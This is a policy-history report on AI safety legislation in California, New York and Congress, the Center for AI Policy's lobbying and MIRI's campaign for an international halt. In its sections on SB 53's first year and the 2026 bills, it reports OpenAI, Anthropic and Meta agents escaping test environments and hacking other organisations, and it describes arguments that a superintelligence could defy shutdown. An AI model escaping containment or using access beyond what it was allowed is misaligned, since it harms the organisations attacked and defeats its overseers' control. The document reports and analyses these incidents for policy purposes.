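On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had enlisted leading experts to help the state, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The leaders of the resulting working group included the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025.

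The working group called its approach "trust but verify." It argued that companies know the most about their own models and should design their own safety practices, while the state should require them to disclose those practices and let outsiders check them. The group took no position on any particular bill, but it called for more transparency and independent scrutiny. It also noted that AI capabilities had "rapidly improved" since the veto, according to the press report *California is trying to regulate its AI giants — again*.

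Three weeks later, on 9 July, Wiener expanded a smaller bill, SB 53, into a transparency law for the largest AI companies. His office said in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that the new provisions drew on the working group's recommendations. The recommendations were a good source and also politically useful, because Newsom would have had difficulty dismissing the advice of experts he had chosen himself.

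Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund sponsored SB 1047 but not SB 53, whose third sponsor was the Secure AI Project.

Legislators then weakened SB 53 too. The July version required companies to hire independent evaluators, but legislators removed this requirement before the final vote, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Companies now have to disclose whether they used outside evaluators instead. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the late amendments, legislators also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and removed whistleblower protection for contractors. They also let companies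 withhold from the public their risk assessments of models used only in-house, as long as the state received summaries.

The working group had asked for both trust and verification. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that SB 53 lacked most of the verification. It said the law holds companies to their own commitments but leaves the state to learn of any breach from journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group also quoted Newsom's verdict that the bill "does a little, not enough".

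SB 53 faced weaker opposition than SB 1047. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the Assembly passed it by 57 to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8. Anthropic supported the bill outright. OpenAI sent Newsom a letter in August 2025 that warned against a patchwork of state rules but did not mention SB 53, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* (2026).

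### New York's RAISE Act

New York Assemblymember Alex Bores wrote the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the state legislature passed in June 2025, three months before California's legislature passed SB 53. An early version's requirement for outside evaluations met fierce opposition. The version that passed still allowed fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations, and barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

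Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after she and legislators agreed on amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. The amendments cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million and removed the restriction on release. New York kept a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. Before Hochul signed, MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, pointed out that matching laws in two large states might better withstand federal attempts to override them.

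The table compares the final text of SB 1047 with the two laws. SB 53's terms come mainly from the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | RAISE Act (takes effect January 2027) | Did the sponsors' aim survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
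| Models and companies covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Over 10^26 operations; heaviest duties for companies with revenue above $500 million | As in SB 53 | Yes |
| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish | Write, follow and publish | Write, follow and publish | Yes |
| Testing before release | Required, with records that let others repeat the tests | Company publishes a summary of its risk assessment | Company assesses risks under its own plan | Partly |
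| Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ability to shut down | Required | Not required | Not required | No |
| Outside audits | Every year | Optional | Optional | No |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Within 72 hours | Partly: SB 53 covers fewer incidents |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Some employees | None | Partly, in California |
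| Customer checks by cloud companies | Required | Not required | Not required | No |
| Fines | Up to 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30%, only after harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Partly |
| Damages for harm | Attorney general could seek them | No such provision | No such provision | No |
| Public computing cluster | CalCompute | CalCompute | None | Yes, in California |

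The San Francisco Public Press reported that SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees in critical safety roles, which excludes thousands of junior staff, freelancers and temporary workers.

In one respect, SB 53 is stricter than the bill Newsom vetoed. A company can be fined for breaking its own safety plan, lying about it or failing to report an incident, even if nobody is harmed. Under SB 1047 as amended in August 2024, a developer would usually have faced no penalty for the same conduct.

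The sponsors partly met their goal of basic precautions for the largest developers, since the law now requires safety plans and incident reports but does not forbid the release of a dangerous model. Neither law meets their goal of holding developers accountable for severe harm. Outside audits returned in Illinois, which in 2026 became the first state to require them, under a bill by Representative Daniel Didech, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

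### Did the failed bill produce the later laws?

The case that SB 1047 led to SB 53 is unusually well documented. Newsom promised a new approach in his veto message and commissioned the working group at the same time. Wiener cited the group's published recommendations when he expanded SB 53. The two bills had the same author and shared two of their three sponsors. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that signing SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by about two years, but without SB 1047 there would have been no veto for Newsom to follow up. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) says SB 53 inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, though Cuéllar, a co-author, had co-led the working group and so had a stake in the group's influence.

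The sponsors may still deserve less credit than this sequence suggests. Wiener had already published a framework in 2023 that would have required safety testing, disclosure to the state and strong liability (*Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*). He might have pursued a similar law without them.

The rival explanation is that SB 53 and the RAISE Act passed because they required little change from the companies. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while "more modest approaches that mirror industrial practice" had become law. Leading AI companies had already promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and the two laws largely turned that promise into a legal duty. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, described SB 53 as requiring a company to adopt a voluntary safety plan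 of its choice, change it as needed, and be honest about it.

But resemblance to industry practice cannot fully explain why SB 53 and the RAISE Act became law when SB 1047 did not, because SB 1047's backers described their bill in the same way. Wiener called it a measure to codify commitments that large AI companies had already made, according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. SB 1047 also included provisions the companies had not already accepted, namely damages, compulsory audits, a shutdown requirement and a legal limit on what they could release. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act contain none of these.

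The two explanations are therefore compatible: SB 1047 helped put a frontier AI law on California's agenda, and industry opposition strongly influenced its contents. Encode and Economic Security California Action receive the grade "documented contribution" because the legislature's analysis lists them as sponsors of SB 53. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund receives "plausible contribution" because its public role ended when SB 1047 failed. The evidence is weaker for New York's RAISE Act. The New York legislature passed its version before SB 53 became law, so California's clearest influence was on the final amendments, which weakened the act.

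A legal duty can be useful even when companies already do what it requires, because they can drop a voluntary promise when it becomes expensive. Its value depends on enforcement, and the first evidence came in 2026.

### The first year of SB 53

Wiener said in February 2026 that it was too soon to judge a law that had been in force for a month, and that audits might return under California's next governor (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). The same week, the Midas Project made the first accusation under the law, alleging that OpenAI had broken it by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in breach of the company's own safety commitments. OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026).

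SB 53 faced a much larger test in July, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from an isolated testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At a state hearing on 10 August, an official of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under the law, said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The law covers a limited set of incidents, such as physical injury or dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model outside an evaluation, and the agents had escaped during an evaluation. Mission Local found that it did not cover similar break-ins by models from Anthropic and Meta either. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the hearing it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

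This is a serious failing by the law's own standard. "Trust but verify" was meant to give the state evidence about risks, but in the most prominent incident of the year the public got its evidence from OpenAI and from researchers OpenAI had invited in. Those researchers agreed to examine only an 18-day period and not to assess whether the company had responded properly.

Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. The bill's text partly supports him, because it defined a safety incident to include a model acting on its own other than at a user's request, or a critical failure of technical controls, and made no exception for tests. But the incident also had to "demonstrably" raise the risk of critical harm, and OpenAI could have argued that a break-in at one software company did not. The ban on unreasonably risky releases would not have helped, since it exempted training and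 reasonable evaluation. Audits might have helped more, because the bill would have required companies to give an outside auditor access to unredacted documents every year from 2026.

Some opponents of SB 1047 have not changed their minds. Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, two of the members of Congress who signed the letter against it, told Mission Local that they did not regret signing, and Khanna still preferred federal regulation. Newsom's office replied to critics that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". OpenAI has shifted its position more than Khanna and Lofgren. On 22 August it asked California to amend SB 53 to require companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

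California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack on 16 November 2026. He called the hack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

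According to press accounts, the suit brings claims under California's public nuisance and unfair competition laws, which are far older than SB 53. Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation and a court order requiring OpenAI to monitor its models and secure its testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If Bonta wins, the courts will have imposed some of the precautions that SB 1047's sponsors wanted to make law in 2024.

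## The Center for AI Policy and frontier AI law in Congress

The Center for AI Policy chose to lobby Congress partly because Congress can override state laws such as SB 53. Four volunteers with no political experience launched the group in June 2023. It ran out of money about two years later, before Congress had passed any of its proposals. By December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three major bills much like what the Center had wanted.

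### What the Center asked for

The Center for AI Policy proposed a "stop button" authority with hardware monitoring, licences and emergency powers. In its launch statement, it also asked for strict liability for extreme harms.

The founders believed that governments would probably have to prevent unsafe AI development for several years, and that they needed to prepare for this. They also promised to tell policymakers openly that they were worried about extinction.

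The Center turned these aims into a model bill, the Responsible AI Act, in April 2024. A second edition in April 2025 relied more on private auditors and less on government officials, to appeal to Republicans. According to Jason Green-Lowe, the executive director, developers of the most advanced models would have to hire private auditors, and a small federal office would check the audits and could block a model's release if they were inadequate. The largest data centres would have to verify their customers' identities, and wholesalers would report sales of 100 or more specialised AI chips in a quarter. If a model caused a catastrophe, its developer would share liability with the companies that built on it, so that the developer could not shift the blame to a partner with no money.

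The Center did not ask for a pause. Green-Lowe thought a global moratorium would probably protect people better than audits, but when his staff raised a ban or a pause with congressional aides they got "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting". Audits got them invited back. (MIRI has since taken its case for a halt to members of Congress.)

### Two years of lobbying

By Green-Lowe's count, the Center held 406 meetings with congressional offices, hosted 20 events and appeared in 46 news stories. It averaged about six full-time staff and reached ten in January 2025, when two lobbyists covered all 535 members of Congress. Its budget was about $1.6 million a year, while Meta alone spent $24 million on lobbying in 2024.

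Green-Lowe wrote that three congressional offices accepted the Center's edits to their bills, for example to give a safety office more power. None of the three bills passed. He would not name the offices because that would break Washington's conventions, so outsiders cannot check his claim.

The Center's endorsements are easier to verify. It backed about a dozen bills, and three of the sponsors quoted it in their press releases. It was the only listed endorser of the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have provided $5 million to develop ways for companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers. These endorsements suggest some offices found the Center useful, but other people had written the bills.

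When the Center ran out of money in May 2025, no federal law required AI developers to test their models for catastrophic risks. Congress had produced two non-binding reports on AI. According to Green-Lowe, they used the word "existential" only in footnotes that dismissed the risk. A bill from Senator Mitt Romney and three colleagues covered only the misuse of AI to make weapons of mass destruction. The Center's goal is therefore rated "not met" for this period.

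Green-Lowe blamed an unusually unproductive Congress for the failure of the bills his staff had edited. That is a fair excuse for small, uncontroversial bills but a weaker one for the Center's main proposal, since he also wrote that Congress was barely willing to discuss binding rules of any kind for American developers.

### Why the Center closed

In 2024, several donors made six-figure donations after half-hour Zoom calls. In 2025, the Center's funding fell by more than half. Green-Lowe listed eight funders that had turned it down, including Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and MIRI. By May, the Center had about $150,000 left, enough for about a month.

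Green-Lowe reported that none of the funders offered a specific criticism. Some told him that other projects looked more promising, some that politics no longer seemed a good way to make AI safer, and some that third parties had advised against a grant. He concluded that donors in the field undervalue advocacy compared with research. His account of the funders' reasons is second-hand, and he gave it while appealing for donations.

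A former research fellow at the Center later put more of the blame on the Center itself. It had hired too quickly and put some people in jobs that did not suit them. Staff disagreed about its direction, and two founding members left early. People who knew the funders told the former fellow that these faults mattered more than any general reluctance to pay for advocacy. Open Philanthropy's large grants to Americans for Responsible Innovation, which also lobbies Congress, support this view. Green-Lowe admitted some of the staffing trouble, writing that much of the original team quit soon after the first professionals arrived.

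### The fight over state laws

Green-Lowe had argued against relying on the states because the federal government might override their laws. Congress nearly did so within weeks of his appeal. President Trump's budget bill contained a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws until the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The moratorium might have prevented California from ever applying SB 53. The vote did not advance the Center's own goal, but it prevented a large setback.

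Supporters of preemption tried again in the defence bill for fiscal year 2026 and failed, as Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports. In December 2025, Trump turned to executive action, ordering the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and making states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

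The privacy group EPIC pointed out that a president cannot repeal a state law, but pressure from the administration may still have worked. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate in a letter that a Utah frontier AI bill was "unfixable". The bill, which passed a House committee without dissent, died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In May, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

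Opponents of preemption gained ground in Congress. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reported that the union federation AFL-CIO and Americans for Responsible Innovation objected, and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the draft.

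When Obernolte and Trahan introduced the safety part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, they limited preemption to risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which stricter state laws would survive. There is a good case that the objectors made a "plausible contribution", because the sponsors had asked for comments on the draft and then moved towards the objectors' position. But the rogue AI incidents of the summer and the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections also came before Trahan's November proposal.

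### Voluntary reviews under Trump

Two days before the June draft appeared, Trump signed an order asking AI companies to give the government early access to new models, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted that the reviews were voluntary.

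The administration also had stronger tools, such as export controls, which forced a halt to access to two Anthropic models on 12 June. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. In the autumn, Trump backed an agreement on safety principles that he called "morally binding", according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force then gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

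These measures overlap with the Center's proposal on testing, audits and the power to stop a model, but they do not meet its goal of passing a law. Green-Lowe explained in 2025 that the Center wanted one because a new president can cancel an executive order, as Trump had done with Biden's.

### Three bills in December 2026

The FRONTIER Act had two rivals by early December. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, followed by a discussion draft. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state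 laws.

The table compares the three with the Center's proposals from 2023 to 2025. It relies mainly on Hashim and colleagues. "None reported" means that published summaries of the bill do not mention the feature.

| Feature | Center for AI Policy | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal regulator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Permission before release | Licence | Not required | Approval required | Models must meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block release |
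| Who tests or audits | Private auditors, checked by a federal office | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Liability | Strict liability for extreme harms | None reported | None reported | Developers liable for unintended actions by their models that affect third parties |
| Hardware monitoring | Chip sales and the largest data centres | None reported | None reported | None reported |
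| Emergency powers | Shut down frontier development | Suspend or restrict a developer's work on a model (July version) | Block dangerous models | Emergency orders to halt |
| Limits on the pace of development | None | None reported | None reported | Regulator could limit growth in capabilities |

Schiff's bill comes closest to the Center's idea of a licence. The SAFE AI Act best matches the liability goal, and it goes beyond anything the Center proposed by letting the regulator set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and require human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues say these powers would in effect let the regulator ban fully automated AI research. However, most of the act's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

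Hardware monitoring is the clearest gap. Green-Lowe considered it essential to any future pause, because the government had no list of the country's data centres and could not quickly find out who was building new ones. Congress has shown more interest in where American chips are exported. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers from both parties were trying in November to add limits on chip sales to China to the annual defence bill.

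As of December 2026, the Center's goal is still "not met" because none of the three bills has become law. The current Congress ends in early January 2027. Any bill it has not passed by then will lapse, and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

### Did the Center influence the bills?

The resemblance is weak evidence of influence, because other people had similar ideas at about the same time. California's SB 1047, introduced two months before the Center published its first model bill, included a new regulator, a shutdown requirement and customer checks by cloud companies. In autumn 2025, after the Center had closed, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory testing of AI models by the Energy Department before release. Their bill covered any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress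 would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

There is better evidence that the June 2026 draft drew on other sources. Hendrix (2026) reported in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that lawyers at DLA Piper thought its frontier rules drew on laws from California, New York and Illinois. The draft would also have given the Commerce Department's AI testing centre a permanent legal basis, an idea MeriTalk traced to a House task force on AI that Obernolte had co-led.

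AI companies were lobbying with their own bills. Anthropic circulated a draft that would let the government block a model only if it posed a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

The incidents of summer 2026, including the Hugging Face hack, may also have influenced the bills. In the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs complained of models that "break out of test environments", and Beyer cited recent incidents and warnings from experts. The June draft already included audits and incident reporting, so the incidents cannot explain everything in the bills, but they are a more likely reason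 for the stronger measures that followed.

The Center's grade for the 2026 bills is "no evidence of contribution". Green-Lowe wrote that his staff met most of the people responsible for AI policy in Congress about once a quarter, so they may well have briefed some who later worked on these bills. But he did not say which offices they persuaded. The grade would change if a sponsor credited the Center or a bill repeated its wording.

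In 2025, Green-Lowe predicted that Congress would act after either a mass movement or a "warning shot", a disaster large enough to change what lawmakers thought necessary. He wanted the Center to have a finished bill and good contacts ready by then, because he believed the AI safety movement had wasted a chance in spring 2023 by having neither. When something like a warning shot came in July 2026, the Center had been out of money for more than a year.

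Lawmakers wrote detailed bills within months of the Center's closure. A funder could reasonably take this as a sign that the closure did little harm, but a group still pressing for hardware monitoring might have got it into one of those bills.

### Money in the 2026 midterms

Both sides also tried to influence who would be elected to vote on these bills. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), launched in August 2025 to discourage AI regulation. It had more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

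Leading the Future had spent only $28.4 million by mid-October 2026, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). It had received no new donations in the third quarter, and Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation after OpenAI staff protested. It even spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a Republican who had co-sponsored a bill requiring companies to be able to shut down their AI systems.

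The super PAC Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against Alex Bores, the author of New York's RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress. He was its most expensive target, and he lost. But the winner, Micah Lasher, also favours "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Other politicians may still have learned from Bores's defeat that writing an AI law could make them a target.

Hashim and Irwin reported these sums on the pro-safety side:

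- Public First, which Anthropic backs, gave another $3 million to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53.
- Tomorrow Together announced $4 million in spending.
- Guardrails Alliance spent $1.2 million against candidates whom Leading the Future supported.

These total $8.2 million, the same amount Leading the Future spent against Bores alone. The list is incomplete, because Public First had given to the Wiener group earlier, but it does not support Hashim and Irwin's suggestion that the safety groups were ready to outspend their opponent.

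Wiener won his race. Abdul El-Sayed, a Michigan Democrat who had called for a ban on superintelligence, won a Senate seat, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). How much the money helped Wiener is hard to judge, since he was already well known in San Francisco and ran in a very good year for Democrats, who won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate.

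In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice. The question combined two issues, and many people who object to data centres are worried about electricity bills or their neighbourhood. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, which suggests that these concerns accounted for much of the 56 per cent.

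The new majorities make hearings and votes on AI safety more likely, but Democrats cannot pass a law alone. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Trump dismissed the industry's calls for regulation in September and described the idea that AI will destroy the world as a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Of the three bills, only the SAFE AI Act had a Republican sponsor in early December. Obernolte had not joined Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, though the two were still talking.

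## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's campaign for an international halt

The Center for AI Policy asked Congress for audits because its staff made no progress when they suggested a pause. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) asked for a halt anyway, after spending most of the previous two decades on research.

### Why MIRI lost hope in research

MIRI had changed its mind about basic questions before. Its founders set out in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders, decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and MIRI took up alignment instead. Its last big research effort began in 2017. In December 2020 Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, wrote that it had "largely failed", and MIRI spent the next two years looking for another plan.

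In MIRI's January 2024 strategy update, Malo Bourgon wrote that MIRI thought alignment research was too slow. Its leaders believed that researchers understood far too little about how to align a system smarter than themselves, and that most of the field either worked on side issues or made assumptions that left out the hardest problems. They also expected to have little time. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median estimate was that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most mental work, was nine years away.

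On 29 November 2023, *Written statement* (Bourgon, 2023) still described MIRI to US senators as a research non-profit that studied the technical challenges of making such AI safe. The January 2024 update put policy and communications ahead of research. MIRI would explain the danger to a broad audience, mainly to build support for an international halt, and some of its remaining research would serve the same purpose.

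Bourgon wrote that such policy efforts "seem very unlikely to save us" but that every other plan looked worse. Failing to get a halt would therefore match MIRI's own prediction and would not show that the pivot was a mistake.

In May 2024 Duleba, then MIRI's communications manager, described how the institute would try to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development. Legislators usually compromise, and MIRI feared a compromise on AI would be useless. It believed legislators would pass strong enough laws only once they understood that misaligned AI would kill everyone, "including their children". MIRI would therefore state its view bluntly, even if some officials stopped inviting its staff to meetings. It wanted to reach policymakers, their trusted advisers (especially on national security) and the voters they need to please. It also wanted to keep talking to technical experts,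 who were the most likely to catch its mistakes.

Other safety groups preferred a more cautious tone, a disagreement that Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes as partly about public relations. These groups thought moderation would keep industry, universities and government willing to talk to them, while MIRI thought the public was tired of carefully tested messages and might turn against AI if someone put the case plainly.

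### The book, the draft treaty and the meetings

Duleba's plan included a new website, a short book for general readers and a detailed online reference to accompany the book. MIRI finished all three, though the website was late. The communications team had two people at the start of 2024, and three more had joined by the end of April. Howe's *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap* reports that the staff disagreed about how outsiders would react to their arguments, and that some were disappointed by how little they had published that year. By December 2025 the team had about seven full-time members, including Yudkowsky and Soares.

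*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, came out on 16 September 2025. It argues that any superintelligence built with methods like today's will kill every person on Earth. According to Lawfare's review, the main steps of the argument are that training an AI to succeed at difficult tasks also trains it to behave as if it wants things, much as a chess program protects its queen because that helps it win, and that developers cannot choose exactly what the system will end up wanting. Soares told the Brazilian magazine Exame that such an AI would not need to hate people to destroy them, because competing with them for resources would be enough (Exame's *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026)).

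MIRI (2025) reported in its December fundraising appeal that the book reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list. A place on a weekly bestseller list is good evidence of a strong launch but a poor measure of how many people read the book. MIRI gave no sales figure, but disclosed that producing and promoting the book had cost far more than it earned. By June 2026, translations were on sale in seven languages.

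Reviewers and public figures disagreed sharply about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its endorsers included Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; Yoshua Bengio; a retired three-star general; and several former directors of the White House National Security Council. *The guru of the AI apocalypse* (Watkins, 2025), in the New Statesman, attributed Yudkowsky's argument to an obsession with death and a fear of a "techno-deity". Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objected that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that the book offered "a daisy chain of thought experiments" instead. The endorsements from national security officials matter most for MIRI's plan, because these were the advisers it had set out to reach.

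MIRI's governance researchers published a draft treaty with the book and later expanded it into a draft international agreement. According to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), they also compared four ways governments might respond to rapid AI progress and concluded that only a halt avoided an unacceptable risk of catastrophe.

Soares told Exame that the United States and China could enforce a halt by controlling advanced chips, since training a frontier model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of them. The two countries could track the chips and let international inspectors monitor them, as with material for nuclear weapons. He thinks an agreement between the two would be enough to stop any company or other country from building superintelligence alone.

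Bourgon, Soares and the governance researchers themselves held most of MIRI's meetings with policymakers. In late 2025 a committee of the Canadian House of Commons invited Bourgon to testify, and the United Nations secretary-general's scientific advisers invited his colleague Aaron Scher to speak about AI verification. MIRI gave no count of its meetings in its December appeal, while the Center for AI Policy reported 406.

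In 2026 MIRI published an article in The Hill, a Washington newspaper, calling on the US government to lead a global halt. It also started AI StopWatch, a daily news service that covers jobs, privacy and robots as well as extinction. MIRI hopes that readers who come for those subjects will become more open to its main argument. This is a gentler approach than the one Duleba described in 2024.

### Who paid for the campaign

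MIRI spent about $7.1 million in 2025, compared with a projected $5.6 million in 2024, and budgeted about $8 million for 2026. It expected its reserves to fall from $16 million at the end of 2024 to $10 million at the end of 2025. MIRI (2024) said it did not know whether the donors who used to fund its alignment research would also fund advocacy.

In December 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) held its first fundraiser in six years. About 350 donors gave $1.8 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had promised to match the first part of the donations, added $1.6 million. The total was 57 per cent of the $6 million target. Early in 2026, an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026).

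These gifts total $16.3 million, and Moskovitz gave more than 60 per cent of that. His donation alone would have covered the Center for AI Policy's budget for six years. MIRI's finances are therefore secure for now, but depend heavily on one donor's opinion of its work.

Some potential donors wanted more information than MIRI gave them. One reader of the 2024 update complained that it contained "barely any details" of the year's work, and a staff member replied that MIRI had spent much of the year hiring and preparing. A commenter on MIRI's 2025 fundraiser asked for a list of its outputs and budgets over several years. The December 2025 appeal included more detail on outputs and budgets, but still little that would let an outsider measure MIRI's influence on policy.

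### Did the book change minds in Congress?

MIRI was cautious at first, writing in December 2025 that "it seems early to confidently assess the book's impact." The organization was encouraged that journalists now routinely mentioned the possibility of a rogue superintelligence, and that several members of Congress, whom it did not name, had said the book had a valuable effect on their thinking. It added that it remained to be seen how much of this would lead to action.

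One member of Congress, California Democrat Brad Sherman, held up a copy of the book at a hearing, recommended it and complained that AI companies were neglecting the problem it described. This is good evidence that the book was useful to a politician who wanted to make the argument, but not that it changed his mind, because he had already spoken about the dangers of superintelligence in 2007.

The best-known claim that the book changed someone's mind concerns Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI and shares many of MIRI's worries, wrote in autumn 2026 that the book had directly convinced Casar of the risk of extinction. If he is right, this would be MIRI's most important success in Congress, because Casar and the independent senator Bernie Sanders wrote the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill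 would ban superintelligence permanently, pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, and direct the United States to seek international agreements.

Casar's words closely fit MIRI's argument. In an interview in WYSO's *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (2026), he described superintelligence as an "AI superweapon" that could defy commands to turn it off. Two days later he called for an "enforceable and verifiable treaty with China", according to MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar*. He compared the AI race to a car speeding towards a cliff, and Soares had used a similar image, of a bus and a cliff, in his interview with Exame in August. But the image is obvious, and Casar could have picked up the argument elsewhere, for example from the forum Sanders held in April on the "existential threat" of AI.

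Casar has also given reasons that have little to do with the book. In February 2026 he was worried about the government using AI for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Progressive Caucus's *'Flashing Red Siren… Congress Must Act'*. After OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations, he and other members asked for hearings in a letter published by his office. In early September he also attacked "AI oligarchs" and warned about job losses, according to Common Dreams' *'We Don't Have to Let It Happen'* (2026).

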